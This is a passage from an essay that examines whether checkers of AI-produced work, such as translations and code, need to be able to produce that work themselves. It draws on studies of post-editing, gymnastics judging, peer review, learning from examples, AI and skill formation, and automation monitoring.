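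Minder and colleagues' results suggest that a better draft doesn't always lead to a better final text. Of the three systems they tested, DeepL produced the best drafts, but Systran's scored higher after correction (89.7 out of 100, compared with 84.5). About a quarter of DeepL's errors concerned meaning, compared with about a tenth of Systran's, so Systran's may have been easier to spot. Automation bias could also have led people to trust the better drafts too much. But with only 24 texts spread over three systems, the difference may be due to chance.

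Those were specialised translation systems, but large language models also make serious errors, mostly on unfamiliar material. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested three commercial models on texts by the ancient Greek physician Galen and failed any translation with a critical error. The pass rate was 87% for a previously translated expository text and 43% for a previously untranslated text about drugs. Some of the failed translations were otherwise adequate, and the paper advises expert users to check technical terms against the Greek.

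The accuracy of a machine translation also depends on the target language. In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026), bilingual annotators who examined samples for errors in a model's reasoning found the translations into Spanish largely faithful to the English, but not those into Urdu. A client who reads neither Spanish nor Urdu has no way to tell these cases apart.

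It is less clear whether post-editors of current AI output miss more errors than translators would make themselves. In Nitzke's experiment, post-editors who had the source text left half as many content errors as translators made, but the experiment used Google Translate in 2012. *QE4PE* (2025), a study of tools that highlight likely errors for post-editors, observes that research on post-editing generally measures productivity, such as words per minute, so there is little evidence on what post-editors miss.

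The share of errors that people miss can also rise while the final text improves. Suppose an old system makes ten errors of meaning and the corrector catches nine, while a new one makes two and the corrector catches one. One error remains in each case, but the corrector has gone from missing 10% of the errors to missing half. If the new system made only one error, the final text could be no worse than before even if the corrector did nothing.

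A corrector who can't read the source can now ask another AI model whether the translation matches it. That would probably catch the missing "nicht". However, the corrector would rely on the second model to read the German, and couldn't judge for themselves which model was right if the two disagreed.

### Paying for correction

Using monolingual correctors to save money is an old idea, which Krings and Koby challenged in *Repairing Texts* with experiments on post-editing with and without the source text. But employers can also save by paying translators less to correct than to translate. Rajpal (2026) cites earlier research on translation companies in *From Producing to Validating* and reports that clients price post-editing at a discount to translation from scratch. Rajpal gives no figure for the discount, but argues that it is unfair because repairing fluent but wrong text can take more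 care than translating from scratch.

Low pay may also affect what the corrector checks. Picinini and Castilho's translators rated the time checking required at 6.5 out of 10 with the source and 3.75 without it. A post-editor paid by the word can therefore earn more per hour by reading only the translation and looking at the source when something seems odd. A post-editor who works this way will miss much the same errors as someone who can't read the source, so hiring a bilingual may not improve the check much.

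Translators disagree about how post-editing affects their profession. Slator's *Post-Editing Machine Translation Research 2022* reports that some find it tedious and that one study suggested it could deprofessionalise translators. Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra argue that post-editing is a complex task requiring specific competencies.

Rajpal argues that people who only correct machine drafts lose their skills through disuse, but doesn't measure any loss. Nitzke's experiment gives a reason to expect it. People looked up an average of 5.3 problem words or phrases per session when translating from scratch, compared with 2.8 when correcting a draft with the source. People who only correct drafts therefore get less practice solving these problems. But if they compare each sentence with the source, they still read both languages all day, so the knowledge needed for checking may last longer than the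 ability to write a good translation.

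## Professions that judge work they do not make

In some professions, unlike translation, many checkers have never done the work or couldn't do it. Many auditors have never kept a company's books, and some gymnastics judges score vaults they could never perform. Philosophers in ancient Greece already argued about cases like these.

### The doctor and the dinner

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether there could be a general science of telling knowledge from ignorance, and argues that it would not let someone who knows no medicine expose a false doctor. An examiner has to judge, in cases of health and disease, whether what the doctor says is true and what the doctor does is right. This requires knowing medicine, so the examiner "would have to be a doctor" as well.

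The argument shows that the examiner needs medical knowledge, but not that the examiner must have treated patients, unless there is no other way to get that knowledge. Socrates also considers only the doctor's words and actions. He leaves out whether the patients recover, which a layperson can see, though a few recoveries are weak evidence of the doctor's skill.

In Book III of the *Politics*, Aristotle asks whether ordinary citizens are fit to judge their officials. He considers the objection that if only a doctor can judge a doctor's treatment, perhaps only a statesman can judge a statesman. Aristotle replies that people who have studied medicine without practising it can judge treatment too. He adds that in some arts the maker isn't the best judge. The family that lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a steersman judges a tiller better than the carpenter who made it, and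 dinner guests judge a meal better than the cook.

These two positions can be reconciled because they concern different kinds of judgment. Aristotle's examples are about whether a thing suits its user, while Socrates asks whether the doctor's reasoning and treatment are sound. A family knows that its kitchen is dark and its stairs are too steep, but it won't know that the builder left out a steel beam until the ceiling sags. Checking, as defined here, includes both kinds of judgment.

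### Grading a grammar test

The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave a modern version of Socrates' view in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They argued that doing a task well often takes the same skills as recognising whether someone has done it well, so unskilled people can't see their own mistakes. In tests of humour, logic and grammar, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd.

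A gap like that can appear even if nobody is better than anyone else at judging their own work. Suppose every student guesses "65th percentile", because most people think they are slightly above average. The bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12.5th percentile, overestimate themselves by more than 50 points, and the top quarter underestimate themselves by about 22. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller raised a similar objection in 2002. They attributed most of the pattern to this general optimism and to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to go with less extreme estimates.

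That objection doesn't cover one part of the study, in which students graded other people's grammar tests. The weakest students were worse at telling which tests had been done well. But taking the test was already a form of checking, because students had to decide whether part of each sentence was correct or should be replaced by another wording. The result shows that people who are bad at checking sentences are also bad at grading such checks, but it is little evidence about whether checkers need to be able to write.

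### Fluent in physics

The sociologist Harry Collins began a long study of gravitational-wave physicists in the mid-1990s. By the end of the decade he was having technical conversations with them like those they had with each other, although he was not a physicist. He called this ability "interactional expertise", meaning fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work.

*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) argues that a community needs both practice and language to develop its understanding of the world, but that an individual can acquire this understanding from the language alone. Collins thinks that a lion cub that could talk and grew up among people would learn to recognise chairs as it learned to speak, even though its legs don't bend in the right way to use them. Collins and Evans claim that an understanding acquired this way can be as good as a practitioner's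 for making technical judgements. If they are right, premise 2 is false, because people could learn to judge work by talking to those who produce it.

An imitation game tests whether someone who can talk about a field but not practise it can pass for a practitioner. A questioner who knows the field asks both people open questions, then tries to work out which is which. *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (Mind Hacks, 2008) describes a version in which questioners couldn't tell colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision by talking to them about colour. People without perfect pitch were much worse at passing for people who have it, presumably because they hadn't spent their lives among such people.

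Collins also took the test posing as a gravitational-wave physicist (*Spot the physicist*, Physics World). Nine physicists compared Collins's written answers with a real physicist's. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins as the real physicist (*Sociologist fools physics judges*, Nature, 2006).

However, these games test whether people can talk like practitioners, not whether they can find errors, as a checker must. In 2000 Collins had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors four kilometres long. Collins argued that experience with a 40-metre prototype had not taught Barish enough about noise to build the large detectors with confidence, though they later worked. Collins could follow Barish's replies and answer them, but he had taken his argument from a disaffected LIGO scientist, so the exchange doesn't show that he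 could have found a flaw on his own.

Collins and Evans also suggest that this kind of expertise depends on regular contact with people who do the work. Without it, the ability to talk about the work would fade or become distorted. They say this still needs testing, and their wider scheme has critics. *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014), for example, argues that it is inconsistent and vague. But if Collins and Evans are right, a company could train code reviewers who had never programmed, as long as the reviewers could talk regularly to programmers.

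### Choosing between experts

Someone who can't judge a piece of work may still be able to judge the people who vouch for it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when two experts disagree:

- the arguments each expert gives, including how well each answers the other
- whether other experts agree
- what people who assess experts think of them, which includes their qualifications
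- signs of bias or a financial interest
- their track records

Laypeople find it difficult to judge experts' arguments directly, because they may be unable to assess the premises without expertise. They can notice that one expert answers objections while the other ignores them, but that may show only who is better at debating. Agreement among experts is useful only if they reached it at least partly independently. Ten followers who repeat whatever their teacher says add no evidence beyond the teacher's opinion, and agreement among AI models trained on much the same text may be similarly uninformative.

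Goldman thinks track records can be the best evidence of whom to trust. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens when an astronomer predicted. A manager could likewise count how often the changes each code reviewer approved later caused an outage. This might show which reviewer to trust, but it wouldn't show whether a new change is sound, so someone still has to be able to judge the code.

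### Who has to have done the job

Auditors usually join an accountancy firm from university and learn by working on audits. US law forbids them to keep the books of a listed company they audit. They can compare the accounts with published standards and ask the company for invoices, bank records and explanations. These checks work less well against fraud, which Kahneman and Klein cite as something auditors may judge badly. A dishonest company supplies false explanations, and auditors may never learn of a fraud they missed.

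American employers usually want building inspectors to have worked in a construction trade. But an inspector who was a carpenter may also have to pass or fail wiring and plumbing, and has probably never installed either. Inspectors also visit during construction, because plasterboard later hides much of what they need to see. A reviewer who sees only a finished program doesn't have that advantage.

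Publishers don't require their editors to have written books. Maxwell Perkins, who edited F. Scott Fitzgerald and Ernest Hemingway, never published a novel, although he had been a newspaper reporter. An editor who thinks that a chapter drags can ask the author what it is for and leave the rewriting to them. The editor therefore needs to be good at noticing problems and finding where they are, but much less good at fixing them.

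In Britain and the United States, appeal judges have normally practised law, while Germany appoints many judges soon after their legal training. Appeal judges in all three countries write their own judgments, so they are closer to producers than auditors are. They also have the trial judge's written reasons. American appeal courts decide questions of law afresh but mostly defer to the trial court on facts, partly because the appeal judges didn't see the witnesses. It is hard to measure whether appeal judges with trial experience are more accurate, because there is seldom an independent way to tell which decision was right.

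Critics need no experience of making what they judge. François Truffaut, for example, was a film critic before he directed a feature. A critic who says a film is enjoyable judges it as Aristotle's diner judges a meal. But critics rarely get feedback that shows they were wrong, and their judgements can be unstable. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008), Robert Hodgson had judges taste the same wine three times without telling them. Only about a tenth of them kept their scores within a single medal category.

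Entry rules like these are weak evidence either way. An employer may ask for experience because it helps people judge, because it earns them respect on a building site, or because the employer has always asked for it. In German dressage, future judges must have won medals as riders, and French judo has a similar rule. Pizzera (2015) says in *The role of embodied cognition in sports officiating* that researchers still need to compare the value of such experience with that of practice in judging.

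### Can a gymnastics judge do the vault?

Gymnastics is one of the few fields where researchers have compared judges who can perform a skill with judges who can't. In an experiment by Pizzera, 58 judges scored videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. Expert judges had set the correct scores using slow-motion replays. Judges who could perform the skill themselves came closer to those scores. This ability accounted for 26% of the variance in the judges' results, and adding their years of judging, watching or doing other gymnastics didn't improve the prediction.

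A later experiment on the vault, *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges* (2018), had a different result. Among its 35 judges, those who could perform the vault were no more accurate than those who couldn't, but those with a higher judging licence were more accurate than those with a lower one. Judges who could perform the vault still looked at much the same parts of the gymnast as those with a higher licence. With only 35 judges, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from being able to perform the vault.

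*Judging performance in gymnastics*, by Heinen, Vinken and Velentzas, separated experience of judging from experience of performing more cleanly. It compared 23 licensed judges who had never been able to do a handspring vault with 23 sports students who could do one but had no training as judges. Everyone scored the same 20 vaults from 0 to 8, after seeing three examples with their typical scores. The students scored the vaults about a point lower on average, but the two groups ranked them in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.87).

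The judges and students ranked the vaults similarly, but they seem to have done so in different ways. Nine measurements, such as speed at take-off, accounted for 68% of the variation in the judges' scores. The students' scores depended more on how closely the whole movement resembled a model vault. The study had no independent set of correct scores, so it shows that the groups agreed, but not that both were right. The judges had done some basic gymnastics, so Ryle could say they had the modest mastery he requires.

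Judging experience also matters. *Professional Experience Moderates Behavioral Performance and Sensorimotor-Related Cortical Activity During Scoring Decision-Making* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 international aerobic gymnastics judges, who had officiated for an average of 14.5 years, with 26 judges with lower qualifications, who had averaged two. The international judges judged both the difficulty of moves and their execution more accurately. They were also 14 years older on average, so current fitness or agility probably doesn't explain their advantage. Differences in their past careers as gymnasts, or in who gets promoted, could still explain part of it.

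Results from other sports are mixed. Pizzera and Raab studied 370 officials in four sports. Officiating experience best predicted performance in handball, ice hockey and trampolining, and having competed also predicted it in ice hockey and trampolining. For football referees, years spent watching the game mattered more. But Pizzera and Raab measured performance with written exams and observers' ratings, which are less objective than scores on a set of videos.

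Watching a sport without playing it doesn't always make people better at judging it. Pizzera describes an experiment in which people watched film of football tackles and judged whether a player had been fouled or had dived. Referees and skilled players did best. Football fans who used wheelchairs, and so had watched a lot of football without playing it, did no better than novices. In a similar test on pole vaulting, judges and athletes were about equally accurate at spotting rule violations, and spectators were worse.

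This fits the basketball study, in which players predicted free throws better than coaches and journalists. But most referees were once players, so their success doesn't show that training in judging can replace playing. Heinen and colleagues' judges are better evidence that it can. The vault studies suggest that trained judges can score well without being able to perform the skill themselves, but the beam study suggests that this inability makes them less accurate for some skills.

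### Researchers who miss the errors

If the skill to write research papers were enough for checking them, researchers would be good at finding errors in them. The British Medical Journal (BMJ) tested this by planting errors in papers and sending them to its reviewers.

In a trial published in 1998, Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that a journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Smith, who edited the journal, reports in *Peer review* (1997) that nobody noticed more than five and 16% noticed none. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, made no difference to how many weaknesses they found.

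Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 reviewers three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008). Some reviewers received training between papers, either in person or from a self-taught package.

| Paper | Errors planted | Average number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee's trial | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter's trial, paper 1 | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
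| Schroter's trial, paper 2 | 9 major | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter's trial, paper 3 | 9 major | 3.0 | 33% |

The training had only a slight effect. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors.

The reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor at Oxford, wrote to Times Higher Education that she had reviewed one of the BMJ's test papers. She listed three fatal flaws, offered to look for more, and never heard back. She suspects many reviewers did much the same, since one fatal flaw already makes a paper unpublishable.

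But Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who rejected a paper listed more errors than those who didn't. If stopping early were the main explanation, they should have listed fewer, because only they had a reason to stop. The most commonly reported error was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with less than 40% of the others. A reviewer who noticed such a serious flaw would hardly have let the paper through without mentioning it, so it's likely that many reviewers did miss it.

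The trials show that an organisation can't assume its checkers will catch most serious errors just because they can do the work. But the trials don't show that research experience is useless to a reviewer, because they had no comparison group of people who had never done research. Non-researchers might have found even fewer errors.

### What outsiders can judge well

Stable standards help people judge work they have little experience of making. CONSORT, a widely used standard, lists what a report of a clinical trial should state, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers with training and an online tool based on CONSORT spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than journals' usual review process did. The tool is suited to finding omissions that are the same from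 one trial to the next, but it would be less useful for deciding whether a trial had asked a sensible question.

Outsiders also judge work better when they can find out why the maker did something. An auditor can ask for the invoice behind a payment, and an appeal judge can read the trial judge's reasons. An AI model will explain its code on request, but that explanation, like a company's account of its own finances, needs to be checked against independent evidence, such as a test that would fail if the explanation were wrong.

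Feedback on past judgements is probably the hardest advantage to provide outside sport. A gymnastics judge in training can compare a score with an expert panel's within seconds. The BMJ's reviewers do not normally learn which errors they missed, so years of reviewing may teach them little. An employer could plant faults in AI-written work and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed, whether or not those reviewers had ever produced such work.

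People who judge work they don't make are usually most reliable about whether it suits its users. A nurse can tell that new ward software hides the patient's allergies behind three menus, a problem its programmers may have overlooked. But the nurse can't tell from the screen that two doctors who save a record at the same moment will erase each other's notes. A hospital needs both kinds of fault checked, and the case for requiring programming skill is much stronger for whoever checks for the second.

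## Learning to check without learning to produce

If premise 4 is right, a company that wants good code reviewers in ten years has to keep junior staff writing code. Otherwise, it could directly teach recruits to find faults and leave the writing to AI. Psychologists have studied parts of this question for decades, mostly in school mathematics, by comparing people who solve problems with people who study or correct someone else's solutions.

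### Studying solutions or working them out

Beginners often learn more from reading solved problems than from solving the same problems themselves, which psychologists call the worked-example effect. John Sweller's explanation is that a beginner solving 3(x + 2) = 21 spends most of their attention looking for the next step, while a beginner who reads the solution (divide both sides by 3, then subtract 2) can notice the method, which works for every equation of that form. Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues compared two versions of a good computer tutor in *The worked-example effect*. In one experiment, students whose version included worked examples learned about as much as the other students in less time.

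This seems to favour training checkers by having them read solutions, since that is what their job involves. However, according to Renkl (1999), in *Learning mathematics from worked-out examples*, learners benefit noticeably only if they process the examples actively, for instance by asking themselves why the division by 3 comes first.

The advantage of studying examples also reverses as people gain skill, because experienced learners already know the method an example would show. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, infers that students should move from mostly studying to mostly producing. But in a 2013 study with a tutor for SQL, a language for searching databases, Najar and Mitrovic concluded that alternating examples with problems was best for novices and advanced students alike.

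The generation effect also favours producing. People who see "rapid – f___" and supply "fast" remember the word better than people who read "rapid – fast". A 2007 meta-analysis by Sharon Bertsch and colleagues put the advantage at about 0.4 standard deviations. Like the programmers' memory of their own code, this effect is little help in checking somebody else's work.

The other finding is "productive failure". Students try a problem before being taught how to solve it, usually fail, and then get a lesson. Nachtigall cites several reviews in which this order improved students' grasp of concepts, though it doesn't work for every topic. For premise 4, the question is whether students have to make the failed attempts themselves. In 2014, Manu Kapur had some pupils attempt a problem and others evaluate earlier pupils' solutions, before both groups had the same lesson. Afterwards, the groups carried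 out the method about equally well, but the pupils who had made their own attempts understood the concepts better and applied them better to new problems. Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2021), in *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction*, still considered the evidence on this point inconclusive. If Kapur's result holds, producing helps people learn to judge, but that doesn't mean they can't learn to judge without it.

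### Finding mistakes in other people's solutions

Some experiments come closer to training checkers, because they give learners incorrect solutions to study. Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl (2007) taught university students probability using either only correct worked solutions or a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. Students who already knew some probability did better on unfamiliar problems after studying the mixture, but beginners did better after studying only correct solutions. Beginners learned more from the incorrect solutions when Große and Renkl highlighted the errors than when the students had to find them on their own.

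Later experiments with children were more encouraging. In *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples for Learning*, Durkin (2009) randomly assigned 74 pupils in their fourth or fifth year of school to compare either a correct and an incorrect example about decimals or two correct ones. Those who saw incorrect examples learned the correct procedures better and remembered more of the key concepts. Durkin and Bethany Rittle-Johnson published the work in 2012.

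*Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system* (Adams, McLaren and colleagues, 2014) bears more directly on premise 4. In the study, 208 middle-school pupils practised decimals. One group solved problems and got feedback. The other group had to find, explain and correct errors in a fictional student's work, such as thinking that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7.

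The two groups did about equally well on a test straight afterwards, but a week later the error-finding group scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher. Pupils in that group were also better at judging whether their own answers were right. The Learning Scientists' *Learning Math from Errors* notes that the method tended to work for pupils of varying ability, although pupils liked it less than solving problems. McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015), in *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*, repeated the study with 390 pupils, and the error-finding group again did better on the delayed test.

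In these two studies, pupils learned more from practice at checking than from practice at producing, the opposite of what premise 4 implies. But the pupils in Adams and colleagues' study also corrected the errors, so they produced right answers, and they had presumably been taught decimals before. There are also far fewer common misconceptions about decimals to practise on than ways for a program to go wrong.

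Seeing other people's errors may not be enough preparation for such varied work. Wong (2023) found that learners applied ideas to a distant subject better when they had deliberately made errors and corrected them. Studying somebody else's errors did not have this effect, even alongside the right answers. A trainer could therefore have trainee reviewers plant bugs in working programs for one another to find. Planting a convincing bug takes some production skill, but much less than writing the program.

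### Judging whether a proof is valid

Proofs are a harder test than decimals, because every line of an argument can be true even though the argument doesn't prove the theorem. Suppose a student is asked to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too, and writes: "Let n = 3m. Then n² = 9m² = 3(3m²), so n² is a multiple of 3." The algebra is right, so a reader who checks only the algebra will accept the proof. But the student has assumed that n is a multiple of 3, which is what they were supposed to prove.

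Annie and John Selden (2003) showed eight undergraduates four arguments for this theorem, only one of which proved it. The undergraduates' first judgements were right slightly less than half the time, no better than guessing. After they reread and discussed the arguments in an interview, about four-fifths of their judgements were right. Much of their initial trouble therefore seems to have come from how they read, as it did for the programmers who found far more security flaws once somebody told them to look.

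Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock (2012) tracked the eyes of 18 first-year students and 12 mathematicians as they read purported proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on the formulas, while the mathematicians looked back and forth more often between neighbouring lines, presumably to work out whether one followed from the other. Even mathematicians with years of experience writing proofs still disagree about whether some proofs are valid. In a later survey by Inglis, Alcock and two colleagues, about a quarter of 109 mathematicians accepted a short calculus proof and the rest rejected it.

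Teachers can directly train students to read this way. In 2014 Hodds, Alcock and Inglis gave students a short booklet on how to explain a proof to themselves by stating the idea behind each line and linking it to earlier lines. Students who used the booklet gave better explanations and scored higher on a test of proof comprehension than those who didn't. In an experiment during an ordinary lecture, the benefit was still there about three weeks later.

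The booklet didn't require anyone to write a proof, but the students already had to write proofs for their university mathematics courses. The booklet may work only for people who have some practice at this. Osano recommends that students "construct before you delegate", but leaves open whether they have to, or whether it only seems so because mathematics teachers have always taught that way. The test also measured whether students understood valid proofs, not whether they could reject invalid ones.

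### Fifty-two developers and a new library

In the experiments described so far, people learned without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what happens when AI can produce the work for them. They recruited 52 developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run and writing a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. A randomly chosen half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked.

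Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio, but not writing code, so it tested skills that a reviewer needs. According to Anthropic, which supported the study, developers with the assistant averaged 50% and those without it averaged 67%. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, but their group still did better on the quiz.

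The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Both groups had read code during the tasks, but the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin think this is how they became better at debugging. If so, the useful part of writing code was getting stuck on errors, and a trainer might be able to provide that by having learners fix broken programs instead of writing their own.

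Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
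| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or verify their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the developers without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

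The two people with the highest scores matter most for premise 4 because they let AI write the code and then made sure they understood it. That is close to how a company might train a reviewer who doesn't program. But two people are far too few to rely on, and both had been programming for at least a year. The lowest scores came from people who had AI do the checking too.

The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it is weak evidence of what participants would have remembered a month later. The AI group also had no instructions to look for errors. The trial suggests that novices don't learn to check just by supervising AI, but it doesn't show how well they would do if somebody taught them.

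### When AI helps people learn

Other trials from 2026 found that using AI improved people's later performance without it. In Contractor and Reyes' *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, both times without AI. Some of them broke the rules on the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the 0.28 to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, but the 0.21 gain narrowly missed statistical significance.

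A much larger trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in three experiments. People practised fractions or reading comprehension for 10 to 15 minutes, with or without GPT-5, then answered three more questions alone. Those who had used AI got fewer right and tended to skip more.

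| Trial | People | Effect of AI access on later unaided scores (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin, new Python library | 52 | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | 305 | −0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions again | 585 | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | −0.42 |
| Contractor and Reyes, same day | 211 | +0.28 |
| Contractor and Reyes, a week later | 205 | +0.21 |

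The −0.45 is probably too large. In that experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few practice problems. This removed weak students from the group without AI but kept those in the AI group who had solved enough problems with its help. They fixed this in the second experiment.

Incentives may explain part of the disagreement. Liu's participants earned the same whether their answers were right or wrong, and the assistant already had each solution, so they could finish by typing "answer?". Contractor and Reyes gave students lottery tickets for correct test answers, which gave them a reason to learn the material.

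How people used AI also mattered in both studies. In Liu's second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. Contractor and Reyes found that the few students who had AI do the work for them handed in much better essays at the time, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than those of students who had never had AI.

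These comparisons also depend on what people chose to do, but some experiments have used random assignment. Contractor and Reyes list six that randomly steered some learners away from having AI do the work, for example by giving them a tutor that withholds answers. In four of them, steering raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One was a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. Ordinary access to GPT-4 lowered students' scores on a later exam by 17%, while a version that gave hints did no detectable harm. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that such trials control which tool students get but not how they think, since students can read hints passively too.

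An employer may not have to restrict the tool. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (*Designing Against Deskilling*, 2026) showed some of their 704 participants how much help they had been asking for and what that meant for their skills. This roughly halved the odds that those participants would ask for a full answer, and they did better on a later test without AI. Awarding points for using less help had no detectable effect.

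### How much producing a checker needs

Taken literally, premise 4 looks too strong. Pupils who looked for errors learned decimals at least as well as those who solved problems, and students got better at reading proofs without writing any. Beginners whose programming tutor taught only reading did about as well as those who mostly wrote code. But the results from Kapur's pupils and the debugging scores of the developers who worked without AI reasonably support a weaker version, that some production makes people better checkers.

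The evidence favours combining practice in checking with practice in producing, and changing the mix over time. Beginners would first study correct solutions and explain each step, then study highlighted errors, and only later search for errors themselves. From early on, they would also write small pieces of work without AI, and more of them as they improved. They could ask AI to explain things but not to do the exercises. Producing this work might take a few hours a week instead of a full-time job, though none of the studies measured how many hours are enough.

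The trainer would need to test people without AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) followed students on a mathematics platform after ChatGPT's release. On the kinds of problems AI could easily answer, their results got worse in supervised tests and better in unsupervised ones, so a trainer who saw only the unsupervised results would have thought the students were learning more.

None of these experiments trained people for months to check, but not produce, a kind of work they had never done. Most lasted between a few minutes and a few weeks. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a longer one, in which practising patent lawyers had an AI drafting tool for three months. Senior lawyers then did better than a comparison group on a task without AI. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. All of them were already lawyers, and the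 task was to draft, not to check.

A large software company could run the missing trial. It would randomly assign new reviewers to spend one day a week for a year either writing code by hand or looking for planted bugs, then compare how well the two groups check code unaided. A full test of premise 4 would need some recruits who had never learned to program, and few companies hire reviewers like that.

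## People who monitor work they no longer do

According to Premise 3, people who stop producing work gradually lose the ability to judge it. This problem arose in industry decades before AI could write code, when automatic systems took over routine control of plants and aircraft and left people to monitor them. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how this change can leave people unable to do the job that remains.

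### Bainbridge's argument

For a plant that needs its operator only when something goes wrong, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers often see the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator keeps whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate.
2. That leaves two jobs, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and automation has removed the practice. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, while beginners make it swing above and below the target. After a long spell of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner.
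4. Knowledge of the process fades too. People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they gain this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing what happens.
5. Operators take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual just when they have less of it.

Bainbridge then asks whether an unskilled person could at least do the monitoring. Research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

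The monitor also has to know what the process should be doing. The company installed the computer because it controls the process better than the operator, but the operator still has to judge whether the computer is working properly. If the computer uses more information than a person can, and faster, the operator can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable, which Bainbridge calls an "impossible task".

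These problems can stay hidden for years, because the first people to monitor an automated plant used to run it by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that such plants were "riding on" these operators' skills, which later operators could not be expected to have. Similarly, a software company whose reviewers all learned to program before AI may find that they check AI output well, but the company can infer little from this about how their successors will do.

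Anthropic's "paradox of supervision" is much the same argument applied to code, but a code reviewer's job differs from a plant operator's. The reviewer usually has hours instead of seconds, and Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. A reviewer also reads the work itself rather than a panel of displays, and so practices more of the relevant knowledge. Bainbridge's paper has little data on how quickly skills fade.

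### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues reviewed research on skills that people had stopped using. Gan and Gan summarise the review as finding that skills fade with disuse, and faster in cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than in physical ones. Checking code is a cognitive task that demands accuracy, so the finding suggests that reviewers who stop working with code altogether may lose their skill relatively quickly. It is less clear what the finding means for reviewers who still read code every day.

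Airline pilots are a closer comparison because they keep supervising the flight after the autopilot takes over. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. When only the autopilot was off, a computer display still showed them how to steer. When all the automation was off, they also had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they should be going.

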